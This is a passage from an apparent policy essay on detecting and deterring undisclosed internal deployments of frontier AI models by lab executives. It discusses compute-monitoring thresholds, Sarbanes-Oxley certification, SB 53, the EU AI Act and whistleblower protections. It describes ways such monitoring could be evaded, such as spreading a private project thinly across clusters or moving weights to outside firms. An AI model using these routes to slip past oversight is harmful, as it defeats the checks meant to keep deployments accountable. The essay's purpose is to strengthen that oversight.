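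| Whole fleet, three standard errors | 3,100 chips | 0.07 |
| Fifty clusters, three standard errors each | 440 chips in one cluster | 3.5 |

Testing by cluster is worth the extra false alarms because it would expose a 1,000-chip private project in a single cluster within a week, which neither whole-fleet test would reliably do. It would miss the same project spread across all fifty clusters, 20 chips in each, so the lab still needs the server-by-server comparison.

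That comparison produces far more false alarms. At the rate assumed earlier, about 88 servers a week would be busy without a listed job. If software explained 95% of these, reviewers would still have to ask about more than 200 a year. Even if one of them were a real off-books deployment, over 99% would be innocent. If the regulator were notified about each one, it would soon learn to ignore the notices. If teams explained 98% of those 200-plus cases by the deadline, the regulator would receive only about five notices a year.

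Reviewers should therefore start with a routine question, not an accusation. They should not raise the alarm threshold whenever people complain, because a higher threshold hides real undisclosed projects along with the errors. Changing the threshold should require outside approval, like changing the scheduler's rules. A team that causes many false alarms deserves a closer look, since a reviewer who has closed ten false alarms in a row may not read the eleventh alarm carefully.

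### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

After the accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the controls used to produce it. They must also state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, that involves management.

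Section 906 requires a further certificate. An executive who signs it knowing that the report doesn't comply faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

Several frontier developers now fall under these rules. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so its executives must certify its periodic reports, starting with the first. A newly listed company does not have to publish management's full assessment of its financial controls until its second annual report. SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies as the owner of xAI, went public in June. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years. OpenAI was still private in September, when *Sam Altman says OpenAI's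 IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that its listing had been delayed.

But these certificates cover what a company must tell investors, and a private project on a few servers would seldom be large enough to matter to them. The rules on executives' perks are more likely to apply. Listed companies must disclose a top executive's personal benefits, such as private flights on company jets, once they total $10,000 a year. Each benefit is valued at its extra cost to the company. For a server that would otherwise stand idle, that may be little more than the electricity, about $8,800 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so an executive could use a frontier model privately all year and stay below the limit.

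A disclosure rule therefore needs its own certificate. Each quarter, an executive at the example lab could sign a statement that the inventory lists every model used by them, their office, their direct reports, and any company they control. Executives would find it harder to claim ignorance of these uses than of everything 3,000 employees do. A company charter can't make a false certificate a crime, but an employment contract can make it grounds for dismissal and loss of shares.

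### Whether signing changed behaviour

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The American hospital company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. A judge in a civil case later held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

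The fraud continued for months after the act came into force, but the certificates may have shortened it. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, had signed a false certificate, and in March 2003 he went to prosecutors. One case can't show that signing caused his decision, but it suggests that the certificate may influence deputies more than the person at the top. Many companies now also ask lower-level managers to sign for their own departments. If a cluster administrator at the example lab refused to sign, reviewers could start there.

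Investors seem to have learned little from the first certificates. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, studied the large companies whose executives had to certify their accounts in the summer of 2002 and found no significant market reaction to the certifications. The result is better evidence of what investors already knew than of whether executives behaved better afterwards.

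HealthSouth also shows the trouble with penalties that depend on proving what an executive knew. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require that proof. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief can lose the previous year's bonuses, and an appeals court has held that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. A lab could adopt the same rule for an off-books deployment in an executive's own office. The rule would sometimes punish an executive whom a subordinate had deceived, so the penalty should be limited to pay.

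### What AI law now offers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Late amendments had reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The company, not the executive, would pay the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

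New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Is a report of an off-books deployment protected? |
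|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only if it involves catastrophic risk or a breach of the act |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The act has no whistleblower provisions, but state labour law may apply |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | If the deployment breaches the AI Act |
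| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | None | If it involves a substantial and specific danger or a breach of federal law |

An off-books deployment would rarely trigger any of these reporting deadlines. In California, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and an executive can usually authorise the access. The European code is somewhat broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the company never releases the model.

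#### Who the law protects

SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover few people. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that they apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains servers would probably not qualify, and late amendments removed contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), critics object to this narrowing. California's older labour law protects employees who report violations of the law, so it would give the engineer some protection for reporting a breach of SB 53 but none for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

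A developer could use SB 53 to strengthen a disclosure rule. The statute requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, which must cover the risks of internal use. If the example lab put its inventory requirement in its framework, an off-books deployment would arguably violate state law, and employees who reported it would gain protection. A court might decide that a rule about executives' private projects has too little to do with catastrophic risk. But the lab would at least have to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, so an executive couldn't quietly remove the requirement.

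New York's labour law protects people who report violations of law or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. European law protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act, and requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. Neither law would clearly protect someone who reported that an executive was using a model against the board, unless that use broke a law.

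#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this threshold is much lower than California's, which requires a catastrophic risk. The bill also covers security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology, but an executive's transfer of weights to a friend's company in the United States would not count as such a lapse.

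In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not finished that bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed version with the Senate armed services committee's version. Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to have become law.

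Other federal proposals could help or hurt. A Senate measure described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. A separate draft, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53's protections. On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. If the accord survives, the committee might be a suitable recipient for notices about unexplained deployments.

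Legal protection also depends on proving why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A disclosure rule could require an independent director to approve the dismissal of anyone who had reported an unlisted deployment in the past year. That would slow some justified dismissals, but it would cover few employees at any one time.

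### Whether a rule would push the work into hiding

Sceptics of disclosure rules argue that a determined executive will evade any rule, and that requiring disclosure will drive sensitive work where nobody can see it. Financial regulation offers considerable support for the second claim. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared two ways companies make their profits look better: adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Adjusting estimates became more common until 2002 and declined after Sarbanes-Oxley, while changing the business became more common. The scandals and closer auditing of those years may explain part of the shift, but companies seem to have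 switched to the method that auditors found harder to challenge.

*Why do firms go dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) found a sharp increase after Sarbanes-Oxley in companies that stopped filing reports with the SEC while their shares continued to trade. Many were struggling and wanted to save money, but in others the insiders seemed to be protecting their own interests. A frontier developer's executives could similarly move work to an outside company, which is the best argument for making the disclosure rule apply to a model's weights wherever they are held.

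A rule that displaces evasion is still useful if the remaining options are worse for the evader. A company that cuts research to improve this year's profits is worse off later. An executive who gives up an unlisted model on 125 servers and uses a listed assistant instead keeps some privacy but loses most of the computing power, any special training, and any freedom from safeguards. The auditor should still look for displacement. If off-books deployments disappear while licences to small outside companies double, the rule has probably moved some of the work to those companies.

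Some determined executives will always find a way, as the sceptics also claim. The threat of prison did not prevent the fraud at HealthSouth. But a rule can still deter less determined executives, and there is evidence that making exposure more likely does this. In 2010, Congress began to offer whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money that the SEC collects in large cases. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with others whose employees already had similar incentives under state law. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22%. That reduction is useful, but most of the fraud remained, and a disclosure rule without rewards might achieve less.

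Defenders of disclosure argue that concealment would require more people, leave more evidence and turn an ambiguous choice into a provable violation. The HealthSouth fraud supports the first two points. It needed successive finance chiefs and a staff of accountants to make false entries. The people and the entries both later provided evidence, but it took years for anyone to use it. An AI project may need far fewer people, especially once agents do most of the work, so defenders can't rely on a large conspiracy falling apart.

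The third point is only partly right. Without a rule, an executive who runs a private model can say that nobody had asked for a list. A rule lets a reviewer prove that the model ran and that the inventory omitted it, but proving that the executive knew is much harder, as Scrushy's prosecutors discovered. The rule's immediate consequences should therefore depend only on the missing entry. The reviewers can then suspend the model and notify the directors within days, while an investigator works out who knew about it.
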